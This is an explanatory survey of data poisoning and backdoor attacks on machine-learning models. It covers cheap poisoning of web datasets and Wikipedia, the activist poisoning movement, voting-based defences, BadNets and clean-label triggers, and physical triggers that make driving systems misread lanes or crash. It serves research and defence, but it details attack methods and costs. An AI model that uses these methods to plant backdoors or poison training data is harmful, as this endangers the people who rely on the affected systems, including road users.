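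The buyer cannot change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether controlling the pictures was enough. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025%, whose captions suited the attack, then trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains to see whether anyone still downloaded these collections, and counted requests without returning any pictures. They recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

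Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia, which many language models learn from. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and Wikipedia took these on a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live page straight afterwards.

Both problems have fairly simple remedies. The maintainers of an image collection can publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of every picture, and users can discard pictures that no longer match. The maintainers of six of the ten collections in the study adopted such checks. But a website owner who resizes a picture also changes its hash. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that for some collections about half the pictures would fail the check after a year. For Wikipedia,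 the study recommends copying pages in random order or holding back new edits until trusted moderators have had time to undo the bad ones.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison these collections, and found none. Tramèr thought the incentive to do so might still be too small, but expected it to become large enough for advertisers eventually.

Poisoned text can do harm without elaborate optimisation. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, researchers at New York University inserted medical misinformation into the Pile, a popular collection of training text. According to Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines, and the trained model produced 4.8% more harmful content. Another language model wrote the 2,000 articles of misinformation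 for $5. The researchers estimated that poisoning the same share of the training data of Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100.

TechSpot reported that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning. Models trained on clean data also make medical errors, so the 4.8% increase is a better measure of the poison's effect. The effect is modest, but standard tests of medical knowledge did not reveal it. The university's hospital system, NYU Langone, describes a defence that checks the model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content from the poisoned models. Because the defence is applied after training, it works regardless of how the misinformation got in.

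An attacker can make a model give worse answers to users' ordinary questions, without a trigger, by repeating a false claim many times in its training data. ScienceAlert calls this topic steering, and gives the example of filling the web with pages that claim eating lettuce cures cancer. Topic steering falls between the two kinds of attack on classifiers, because it damages the model's answers on a whole subject rather than one answer, but may leave its overall performance intact.

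The stage of training at which poison enters also matters. Villa and colleagues distinguish between poison in the enormous collections a model first learns from and poison in the smaller sets developers later use to adapt it to a task. Poison in the enormous collections is difficult to detect because nobody can check so much text, whereas a person could at least read a good part of a smaller set.

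### The movement to poison AI

By 2026, some people were openly trying to poison commercial models. In January, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that offers corrupted data to AI companies' web crawlers. Its members reportedly work for major American AI companies. A Reddit group about data poisoning, founded that month, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

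Some people poison data to slow down the AI industry. Many artists want to stop companies from training on their work without permission, and use tools such as Nightshade, which alters a picture in ways that people hardly notice but that interfere with training. An article from The Conversation, reposted on SoylentNews as *is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, compares poisoning to earlier sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls. It argues that breaking the law can be justified when legal practices cause serious injustice. Poisoning may well be illegal, since British and American computer misuse laws could apply.

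TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* sympathises with the artists but argues that the damage will hit the wrong people. Large AI companies filter their data carefully, whereas a hospital or a bank may train a model on a narrow set of documents with fewer checks. False information on the web also misleads human readers. This objection is stronger against invented facts than against Nightshade, because artists apply Nightshade only to their own pictures and it affects only those who train on them.

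It is unclear how much the movement has achieved. Its best-known success was getting a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. But search summaries usually draw on current web pages, so a false post can get into one without any model having trained on it. Supporters also cite a 2025 study in which 250 documents were enough to poison models of various sizes, but the aim there was to plant a backdoor, which is much narrower than making a model generally unreliable.

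### Voting over separate parts of the data

Filters rely on detecting poison, so they can miss a new kind. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a defence that works against any kind of poison, as long as there isn't too much of it. The developers divide the training data into k separate parts and train one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, for instance the sum of its pixel values, so adding one example never moves another to a different part. All k models vote on each input, and the class with the most votes wins.

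An added or removed example affects only one part of the data, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 101 models vote 70 to 31 for "stop". Each vote that switches sides reduces the lead of 39 by two. After 19 switches the vote is still 51 to 50 for "stop", so adding or removing up to 19 examples cannot change the answer, but a 20th could. In general, the guarantee covers a number of changed examples equal to half the lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties.

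Altering an example counts as removing it and adding a new one, and the new version may land in a different part. The same vote is therefore safe against nine altered examples. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors if the attacker's trigger would not work without the poisoned data.

Robust statistics also offers guarantees, but Levine and Feizi point out that these typically concern a model's average accuracy, or how close the model is to one trained on clean data, and that they rely on assumptions about how the clean data are distributed. The vote's guarantee needs no such assumptions and applies to each individual answer.

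The cost is accuracy, since each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German road signs:

| Training data | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed examples that half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
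| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Road signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

For digits, which a network can learn from a few dozen examples, the defence reduces accuracy only slightly. For CIFAR-10, it reduces accuracy to 70%, when the best classifiers exceed 99%, and the guarantee covers the poisoning of only nine of the 50,000 training examples. Using more models does not necessarily help, because models trained on too little data make different predictions and the winning class no longer has a clear lead.

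The defense loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels, because each model can then learn features from all the images and take labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, it reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the predictions for half the test images would have stayed the same even if an attacker had changed 392 labels.

The 2022 method *Finite Aggregation* improves the original guarantee by using each part of the data for several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get an answer right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit if developers use the learning method that needs the fewest examples, so there may be little room for further progress.

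The guarantee can never exceed half the number of models, which is a further obstacle for very large datasets. To withstand the 40,000 pictures that an attacker could have altered in LAION-400M for $60, developers using the original method would have to train at least 160,000 models and run all of them on every input.

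## What a backdoor is and why training learns it

Developers who test a model on clean data will usually notice a loss of accuracy, but they will miss a backdoor, because the model still classifies inputs without the trigger correctly.

### Two conditions

Let f be the trained model, (x, y) an ordinary input with its correct label, and T the operation that adds the trigger, for example by pasting a yellow square into a picture. The attacker chooses a target label y_t. A backdoor meets two conditions:

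- Clean accuracy, Pr[f(x) = y], is about the same as for a model trained on clean data.
- The attack success rate, Pr[f(T(x)) = y_t | y ≠ y_t], is high.

The vertical bar means "given that". *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) uses this formula for the attack success rate. It leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class. Otherwise, a digit classifier with no backdoor would score about 10% for the target 0 by classifying zeros correctly.

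Ordinary errors can also inflate the rate. Suppose a model misreads 40 of 900 nonzero digits as 0 even without a trigger, and a weak trigger adds 43 more. The formula gives 83/900, or 9.2%. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly without the trigger. If the model gets the other 860 digits right, the rate falls to 43/860, or 5%.

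In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained face recognition models to identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as a particular person. They also tested other glasses as wrong triggers. These never had the same effect, so the models were not just giving the target label to every unusual picture.

*Backdoors in Artificial Intelligence* (Kallas, 2025) lists stealth as a further requirement for a backdoor. Attackers usually need stealth, but a clearly visible trigger such as a Post-it note can still activate a backdoor, so stealth is better left out of the definition.

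### The weight that clean data leave alone

The backdoored version of the two-input model has a third input t, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Let c be its weight:

s = 0.75·x1 + x2 − 3 + c·t

With c = 4, the trigger raises the score of (1, 1) from −1.25 to 2.75. If x1 and x2 cannot be negative, the lowest possible score with the trigger is 1, at (0, 0), so every input with the trigger gets a positive score. When t = 0, all scores stay the same.

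The decision boundary is now a plane in three dimensions. Where t = 0, it is still the line through (4, 0) and (0, 3). Where t = 1, it is the line 0.75·x1 + x2 = −1, which no permitted input can reach. A clean validation set contains only points with t = 0, so testing on it cannot show where the boundary lies for t = 1.

Gradient descent on the logistic loss changes each weight in proportion to its input, which for c is t. If z is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, a training step of size η changes c by

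η · (z − p) · t

A poisoned example, which has the trigger and the label "positive", raises c by η·(1 − p), which is always more than zero. Clean examples can move the other weights up or down, but they can't reverse this increase, because t is 0 for them and c stays the same whatever the label.

Suppose c starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and every poisoned example is a copy of (1, 1) with the trigger and the label "positive". For simplicity, assume that the clean data keep the other parameters fixed. The first poisoned example has p = 0.22 and raises c by 0.078. After 20 examples, the model classifies (1, 1) with the trigger as positive. Reaching c = 4 takes about 190 examples, because the steps shrink as p approaches 1.

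In one pass over the data, these 20 examples have the same effect whether they sit among 1,000 clean examples or a million. This result is for a simple model and depends on training taking a separate step for each example. If each step averages the loss over the whole dataset, extra clean data dilute the poison. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would lower c. A real network also has no ready-made input t, so it has to learn to detect the trigger from pixels, using neurons that may also respond to clean pictures.

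### BadNets

Gu and colleagues tested whether an ordinary network can learn such a detector. An attacker could easily build a backdoor from two networks, one to classify the picture and one to detect the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the classifier when the trigger appears. But a customer who outsources training usually specifies the architecture, so the attacker has to train a single network to do both.

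For handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner was dark in all the clean images. They then added copies of training images that had the trigger and a wrong label, and retrained the network. With the single pixel, they tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack success rate was at least 99.91%.

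In another version, the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up, so a 3 became a 4. Here the attacker has a target label for each class instead of a single y_t. The attack worked on more than 99% of images with the trigger, while the average error on clean images fell from 0.50% to 0.48%. The networks had learned first-layer filters that seemed to respond specifically to the trigger.

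The road-sign network detected signs in photographs and classified them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. Gu and colleagues trained three versions, each using a different sticker, to classify a stop sign with that sticker on it as a speed limit.

| Sticker | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean training) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
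| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by up to 12 points, a loss not visible in the average. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious without finding the cause. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it, and the network labelled the photograph "speed limit" with 95% confidence. This shows that a physical trigger can work, but one photograph is not enough to estimate how often.

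They then examined what happens when a customer adapts a backdoored network to Swedish signs by retraining its last layers on clean data. The resulting classifier got 74.9% of clean signs right but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A classifier adapted from a network without a backdoor got 72.7% and 70.2% right, respectively. The backdoor survived because groups of neurons in the earlier layers, which the customer had not retrained, still responded to the trigger. The new last layers no longer turned this response into the attacker's chosen label, so the trigger only caused more errors.

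### Damage and hidden control

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared a backdoor with label flipping, which gives randomly chosen training examples a wrong label. For the backdoor, they put a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of some images and labelled them all as class 0. They trained three simple kinds of model on 8,000 images each. These are the results for handwritten digits:

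| Model and accuracy without poison | Poisoned share | Accuracy after label flipping | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 90.1% | 5% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| | 10% | 85.9% | 89.8% | 98.9% |
| | 20% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Support vector machine, 84.0% | 5% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 99.6% |
| | 10% | 80.5% | 84.2% | 99.6% |
| | 20% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
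| Random forest, 94.8% | 5% | 94.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| | 10% | 94.4% | 94.5% | 100% |
| | 20% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

Random wrong labels contradict the correct labels of similar images, so they lower the model's accuracy on ordinary images. The white square appears almost only in the poisoned images, so the model can fit both those images and the clean data. The random forest resisted label flipping best but was completely vulnerable to the backdoor, so resistance to one kind of poisoning is little evidence of resistance to the other.

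On Fashion-MNIST, the attack success rate was at least 96.7%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed and 2,000 test images, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Their lowest poisoning rate, 5%, was 400 images, so the experiment does not show whether fewer would have been enough.

### Triggers and what they cost the attacker

A network learns a patch easily. When Turner and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, 75 mislabelled images out of 50,000, or 0.15%, were enough to plant the backdoor. But people can see both the patch and the wrong label, such as "bird" on a picture of a dog. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) points out that this mismatch can reveal the poisoned images even when the trigger is invisible.

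A patch can also be an everyday object. Chen and colleagues reached an attack success rate of about 90% with 57 poisoned photographs showing a pair of purple sunglasses. Real glasses were less reliable. In one test, five people wore them in front of a camera. The attack always succeeded for two of them with 40 poisoned photographs, but its success rate for the other three stayed below 100% even with 200.

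A blended trigger covers the whole picture faintly. Chen and colleagues mixed a pattern k into each picture x using the formula

α·k + (1 − α)·x

With α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of 200 becomes 120. A pattern of random noise is hard to see at this strength. After training on 115 such pictures, the model gave the target label to 54% of test pictures with the same α and to 97% with α = 0.5. The two-input model behaves similarly if t can take values between 0 and 1. Training with t = 0.2 raises c, and presenting t = 1 later has five times the effect of t = 0.2. The attacker can therefore hide the trigger in the training data and use a stronger version afterwards. However, a pattern over the entire picture is difficult to produce in front of a camera.

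These 115 pictures were only about 0.02% of the dataset, which had some 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people, or about 470 per person. If the target had an average number of pictures, the poison would make up about a fifth of the pictures under that name. Training also drew the same number of pictures of each person in every pass, so the poison's share of the target class probably mattered more than its share of the whole dataset.

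Sample-specific triggers change with the picture, so a defender has no fixed pattern to search for. A related method, WaNet, bends every picture slightly, so the changes to the pixels depend on what the picture shows. Such triggers are harder for a model to learn. With 10% poisoning in a task based on handwritten digits, Corallo and colleagues measured success rates of 99.9% for a patch but 84% to 87% for warping, with large differences between runs.

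In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker puts the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class. This hardly works by itself, because the model can classify these pictures without the trigger. The two-input model already gives the positive point (4, 4) p = 0.98, so a copy with the trigger raises c by only 0.0018, about 43 times less than a mislabelled copy of (1, 1). Turner and colleagues found that even with the trigger on 25% of the target class, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for only one of the ten classes.

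They solved this by making the pictures harder to classify before adding the trigger. One way is to turn each picture into an adversarial example that people still recognise correctly. In the two-input model, this is like moving a genuine positive from (2, 2) to (1.7, 1.6), where p is 0.47. A copy with the trigger then raises c by 0.053. With 75 altered pictures, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half the classes. When they later removed the trigger from the poisoned pictures, the loss on them was high, which confirms that the model had relied on the trigger to classify them.

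This attack needs more effort and more poisoned pictures. A much fainter trigger failed with 75 of them but worked with 300. Random cropping and mirroring during training also made a trigger in one corner nearly useless, until Turner and colleagues put it in all four corners. Kallas describes a general trade-off in which defenders catch strong triggers but weak ones fail.

### Poison near the boundary

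Most of these attacks choose the pictures to poison at random. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the trigger to move pictures close to the decision boundary, where there are few clean examples.

A classifier of single numbers shows why such examples have disproportionate influence. Suppose the lower examples go up to 3, the upper ones start at 7, and the classifier puts its threshold halfway between the closest examples of the two classes, at 5. A poisoned example at 6 with the label "lower" moves the threshold to 6.5, which still classifies every clean example correctly. If the poisoned example is at 9, among many upper examples, no threshold can fit it without misclassifying some of them. An attacker whose trigger moves every input to 6 therefore needs only the poisoned example at 6 to get those inputs classified as "lower".

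Feng and colleagues apply the same idea to the features a network computes from pictures. They blend a random pattern into pictures from different classes, then adjust it to bring the pictures' features as close together as possible while keeping the pattern faint. Because the pictures come from many classes, their features tend to gather in the sparse region between classes. The attacker uses the pattern as a trigger and adds a few pictures containing it to the training data, and the target class expands to cover the region. Under the paper's assumptions, the share of the region that remains outside the target class shrinks exponentially with the number of poisoned pictures.

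The attack, called Eminence, poisoned 0.01% of the data, which is five pictures for CIFAR-10. Its success rate ranged from 87% to 100% across three datasets and six architectures, including tests where the attacker computed the trigger on a different kind of network.

The comparison with earlier attacks is less convincing. Feng and colleagues state that the BadNets patch needs 7% poisoning to exceed 90% success, but Turner and colleagues found it very effective at 0.15%, so such figures clearly depend on the set-up. The loss of clean accuracy was also not always negligible, although the paper's summary suggests it was. It was usually small on CIFAR-10, but convolutional networks lost between 2.2 and 7.6 percentage points on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. About ten poisoned pictures seem unlikely to do so much damage, so the clean and poisoned models may have differed in some other way.

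### Hard cases for the definition

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes an ordinary network misclassify many pictures. If the pattern produces the same wrong label each time, it meets both conditions for a backdoor. Attack success is high, and clean accuracy is unchanged because nobody has altered the model.

The definition therefore needs a comparison with an honestly trained model. Gu and colleagues include one by requiring that the backdoored model's outputs on inputs with the trigger differ from an honest model's. If a pattern succeeds on 30% of inputs with a clean model and on 99% with a poisoned one, the backdoor accounts for 69 percentage points. This comparison is particularly important for Eminence, whose trigger moves pictures towards the boundary before any poisoning, so some may cross it even with a clean model.

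The comparison also separates backdoors from natural shortcuts. If all the positive examples in an unpoisoned dataset happened to come from one camera that left a mark in the corner, training would raise the weight of that mark just as it raises c, because the gradient doesn't depend on how the mark got there. An attacker who discovered the shortcut could exploit it, but a model trained on the same data without tampering would have it too. Corallo and colleagues describe a similar problem in systems that combine a neural network with logical rules. Such a system can satisfy all its rules even when the network has learned the wrong meanings for the concepts they refer to.

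Their experiments raise a different difficulty, because fixed rules can stop a trigger from producing the target answer. In one task, a network read a handwritten digit and a fixed program multiplied it by a known number from 0 to 9. With 0 as the target, the trigger succeeded 99.9% of the time, since the network only had to read any digit carrying the trigger as 0. With 13 as the target, it never succeeded, because no two digits multiply to 13. Under the definition, such a model has no backdoor for that target, but poisoning may still have changed how it reads digits with the trigger.

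An attacker can also write a backdoor directly into the weights. In the two-input model, an attacker who can edit the weights can set c to 4 without any poisoned examples. Gu and colleagues did something similar to the network that their imaginary Swedish customer would download. They multiplied the input weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger by 20, which reduced the adapted classifier's accuracy on signs with the trigger from 61.6% to 45.1%. Its accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%. Both conditions concern only the model's behaviour, so they also apply to backdoors made this way, which inspecting the training data would not reveal.

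An attacker who controls the architecture can add the separate trigger detector that Gu and colleagues had to do without. If the detector is a fixed rule in the program with no trainable weights, it survives even retraining from scratch. But anyone who compares the program with the intended design may notice it.

Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, use "backdoor" for an attack that installs nothing. They search for a mask that, laid over every input, makes an existing classifier perform a different task. They first made a digit classifier tell the letters A and B apart, counting an output of 4 as A and 8 as B. With the best mask, the classifier was right on 96.5% of new letters.

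They then turned a filter for indecent images into a classifier of people's faces. In the best of three runs, its two outputs, "normal" and "nsfw", matched the labels "black" and "white" in a collection of face photographs 86% of the time. For age and gender, the figure was 64% to 66%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The attack exploits associations the model already contains. The letter experiment shows that these need not be social prejudices.

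This is not a backdoor under the definition that compares the attacked model with an honest one, because here the attacked model is the honest one. It is closer to adversarial reprogramming, an earlier technique that Cerreta and Costa discuss, in which a pattern added to every input makes a network perform another task. Securing the training data and weights therefore does nothing against it. Cerreta and Costa suggest watching for unusual series of queries, because their search needs about ten million. But they ran the filter on their own computer, where each search took about five hours and no provider could have monitored it.

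## Backdoors that make a vehicle steer

A backdoored sign classifier only outputs a wrong label. Whether the vehicle then turns depends on how the rest of its software uses that label, and some driving systems produce no such labels.

### From the camera to the wheels

In a driving pipeline, separate programs handle each stage. A detector finds signs, lane markings and other road users in the camera image. A planner uses these to choose a path, and a controller calculates the steering angle that keeps the car on it. A backdoor in the detector can affect steering only through the planner. If the *BadNets* detector classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the planner may fail to brake, but the error should not make it turn the car. To make the car turn, an attacker would do better to target lane detection, because the planner derives the path from the lane's edges. A planner that also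 uses a map or another sensor may still detect the error.

The other design is a single network that maps camera images directly to a steering angle. Each training example is an image paired with the angle a human driver chose. The attacker adds images that contain the trigger and changes their angles. Because an angle is a continuous number, the backdoor can shift the output by the amount the attacker chose without pushing it across a class boundary.

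A steering network can learn its trigger through an extra term c·t, as the two-input classifier did. Suppose the correct angle is 0°, the trigger adds c degrees, and every poisoned example has a target of 2°. If the loss is half the squared error, each training step of size 0.1 closes a tenth of the gap between c and 2°. The value of c reaches 1.3° after 10 poisoned examples and 1.8° after 20, then settles at 2°. A half-learned backdoor still turns the car, though less sharply, whereas a classifier's label doesn't change until the trigger is strong enough to push the input across the boundary.

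Researchers have planted a backdoor in a neural network that steered a car in a driving simulator, using a roadside billboard as the trigger. The network steered as accurately as before when the billboard was absent. When the billboard was in view, the car turned right and eventually left the road.

### How far two degrees moves a car

When the front wheels turn by an angle δ, a car's heading changes at a rate of v·tan(δ)/L, where v is its speed and L is its wheelbase, the distance between the axles. For small angles in radians, tan(δ) is approximately δ, and the sine of the change in heading is approximately the change itself. The car's sideways movement after t seconds is then

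y = v²·δ·t² / (2L)

A car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m, travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a steering error of 2° (0.035 radians), moves about 1.5 m sideways in one second. By then its heading has changed by 11°, and the approximation is still accurate to about 1%. If the car is 1.8 m wide and starts in the centre of a 3.5 m lane, it has 0.85 m of space on each side and starts to leave the lane after about 0.8 seconds. With the half-learned backdoor's error of 1.3°, it starts to leave after 0.95 seconds.

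The calculation assumes a straight road, tyres that do not slip, and a constant error that nobody corrects. The constant error is the hardest condition for an attacker to meet. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames per second and the trigger works in only three of them. The heading changes by about 1°, and the car drifts sideways at 0.3 m/s. The car would then take about three seconds to reach the edge of the lane, which gives the network about 90 more frames to steer back. To push the car out of its lane in 0.8 seconds, the trigger has to work in about 23 consecutive frames, while the car travels more than 11 m.

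### Measuring an attack on a direction

The attack success rate counts wrong labels, so it does not apply directly to a system that outputs an angle or a path. Researchers can instead report the average deviation, the share of cases in which the deviation exceeds a threshold, or how often the car crashes. These measures can give conflicting results. For example, steering errors that alternate between 2° left and 2° right have an average size of 2°, but the car would drive almost straight.

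Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, measured deviation as the angle between two lines from the car, one to the true end point of its path and one to the end point that the detected lane implied. They call this the rotation angle. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones close together beside the lane, one upright and one lying on its side. They added the cones to between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images, redrew the lane boundaries to bend the wrong way, and trained four types of lane detector on the data. The table shows average rotation angles. Those for the backdoored detectors are averaged over the different numbers of poisoned images.

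| Lane detector | Clean training, cones in view | Backdoored, no cones | Backdoored, cones in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 0.8° | 23.1° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 0.6° | 25.7° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 0.5° | 18.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 2.7° | 24.0° |

An error of 23° shifts a destination 20 m ahead by about 8 m, which is more than two lane widths. The cones barely affected the detectors trained on clean data, so the poisoning must have caused the difference. Even 20 poisoned images, less than 0.6% of the data, produced average errors of 16° to 25°.

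Anyone who checked these images could notice the wrong lane boundaries. Han and colleagues therefore developed a second version that exploits the way developers shrink images before training. At full size, a poisoned image shows a right-hand bend with no cones and has the correct annotation. When the software shrinks it, the few pixels it keeps form a left-hand bend with cones, but the annotation still describes a right-hand bend. This version produced average errors of 21° to 35°. The attack depends on which shrinking method the developers use, but only a few are common, and the attacker can prepare images for each.

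Han and colleagues also tried the attack on two real test vehicles. One, a small unmanned vehicle, interpreted a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. Their pictures and videos of these drives show that the attack can work outside a dataset, but not how often it does.

### Systems that advise or predict

Some newer systems add a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to handle complicated traffic. A conventional planner then turns the model's advice into movements. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained such models to recommend sudden braking or acceleration when a particular object was in view. They used an image editor to add the objects to street scenes. With a football as the trigger, one model recommended braking in 70.5% of the edited test images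 when trained to brake, and acceleration in 65.2% when trained to accelerate. It gave the same advice in about 1% or fewer of the images without a football.

They also tested real photographs of traffic cones, footballs and people holding red balloons. Success rates ranged from 65% to 92%, with the highest rate for the balloon, which triggered advice to accelerate. The attack tended to fail in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles. An attack counted as successful if the model wrote the dangerous recommendation. No car carried it out, and a planner with its own collision check might have rejected it.

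Attackers can also poison a world model, which predicts the next frames of the camera's video. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned 5% of the clips used to train one. They inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames of each poisoned clip and left the next four unchanged, so the model learned to predict that such riders disappear. When they showed it a rider in four consecutive frames, the rider was missing from the predicted video in 92.5% of cases. In 90.3%, the planner drove on when it should have slowed down or stopped, although it had learned only from correct routes. Both happened in 86.2% of cases. In about 4% of cases, the planner made the unsafe decision even though the rider was still visible in the prediction, so some of these may have been ordinary planning errors.

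### Why physical triggers fail

An attacker who edits an image can put the trigger in the same place, at the same size, every time, but on a road the trigger's appearance changes as the car approaches. An A4 sheet 20 m away covers about 0.6° of the camera's view. If the view is 60° wide and the network's input is 800 pixels across, the sheet is about eight pixels wide. A flat picture also looks narrower from the side, and when viewed at 15° to its surface it appears about a quarter of its full width. Sunlight and shadow also change its colours.

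Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, measured how much distance and angle affect whether a trigger works. They trained object detectors to fail completely when a trigger appeared, then filmed different triggers from five angles and five distances between 1 m and 5 m. The table shows the share of frames in which each trigger worked.

| Trigger | Average over angles | Average over distances | At the greatest distance |
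|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 26.7% | 27.3% | 0% |
| Picture of a cat | 49.7% | 32.9% | 0% |
| Chessboard | 51.6% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Picture of a basketball | 47.9% | 37.6% | 0% |
| Real basketball | 76.3% | 75.0% | 40.5% |

The real ball worked much better than the picture of one, probably for two reasons. A ball looks round from every side, and Zhang and colleagues had trained the detector differently. For the flat triggers, every poisoned training image contained the same fixed pattern. For the real ball, they used an image generator to add basketballs that varied from image to image. The detector therefore had to learn what basketballs have in common, which it needs to recognise a new one in a different position. An ordinary object works better than a fixed pattern mainly because the attacker can easily obtain or generate many different views of it.

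Even the basketball trigger worked in fewer than half the frames at the greatest distance, and a car travelling at 15 m/s covers the whole tested range in less than 0.3 seconds. These results are therefore more relevant to a slow vehicle in a car park than to one on a main road.

One version of the attack made the objects in the image disappear from the detector's output, and the other flooded the output with false detections. The false detections also slowed the detector down. In one test on a fast graphics processor, the time per image rose from 5 to 114 milliseconds, long enough for a car at 15 m/s to travel 1.7 m.

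Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, tested a printed trigger on a full-size vehicle in an enclosed area. A language model wrote the vehicle's driving program after learning from 12 examples, six of which the attacker had poisoned. If the passenger's instruction contained a word such as "slowly", the program included a hidden defect that became active when the camera picked up an A4 picture of a dog in a helmet.

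The vehicle was instructed to drive slowly and stop behind a cardboard box, which it always did when the picture was absent. When the picture was present, the camera system recognised the trigger in eight of ten runs, and the vehicle hit the box all eight times. Liu and colleagues blamed a combination of distance and angle for the two runs in which the system missed the trigger. With so few runs, the attack's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. In three of the collisions, the vehicle began to warn and brake in the last half second, far less than the 2.5 seconds that Liu and colleagues give as a driver's average reaction time.

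They had also tested the trigger on a toy-sized vehicle, with 20 trials in each of three tasks, and the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. But this vehicle failed 20% to 25% of the time even without the trigger, so the backdoor may not have caused every failure.

### Triggers that appear by accident

A football can roll into the road by chance, so a backdoor triggered by any football might be discovered during testing or cause a crash at a time the attacker did not choose. To avoid this, Han and colleagues specified both the arrangement and the position of the cones in their trigger, then checked that common traffic datasets did not contain the same combination.

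The model must also learn to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Ni and colleagues paired each poisoned image with the original image and its normal answer. When they left out the originals, the model recommended the dangerous action for nearly every image, with or without the trigger, so it would fail even a basic test.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, where the trigger was a pattern of other cars' movements. In a simulator, the victim car suddenly turned left when two cars passed it at the same time, one on each side. At first it also turned when only one car passed. The researchers added training examples of manoeuvres that resembled the trigger, paired with the correct response. On the easiest map, this cut the failure rate for such manoeuvres from 100% to zero.

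With 10% of the training data poisoned, the victim never reached its destination on any of the three maps when both cars passed together. A more complicated trigger, in which one car braked and another overtook, caused failures in only 56% of drives on the hardest map, compared with 18% for a clean driving program. Using moving cars as the trigger avoids the problems of printed patterns, but the simulator gave the victim precise information about surrounding traffic, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors.

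*Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an even less conspicuous trigger, a particular combination of two cars' speeds and the distance between them. The attacker drives in front and slows down until the combination occurs, which makes the car behind accelerate into the attacker's car. The attacker then claims on the insurance. The study calculates the situations from which the attacker can create this combination. In traffic simulations that started from those situations, the trigger worked almost every time.

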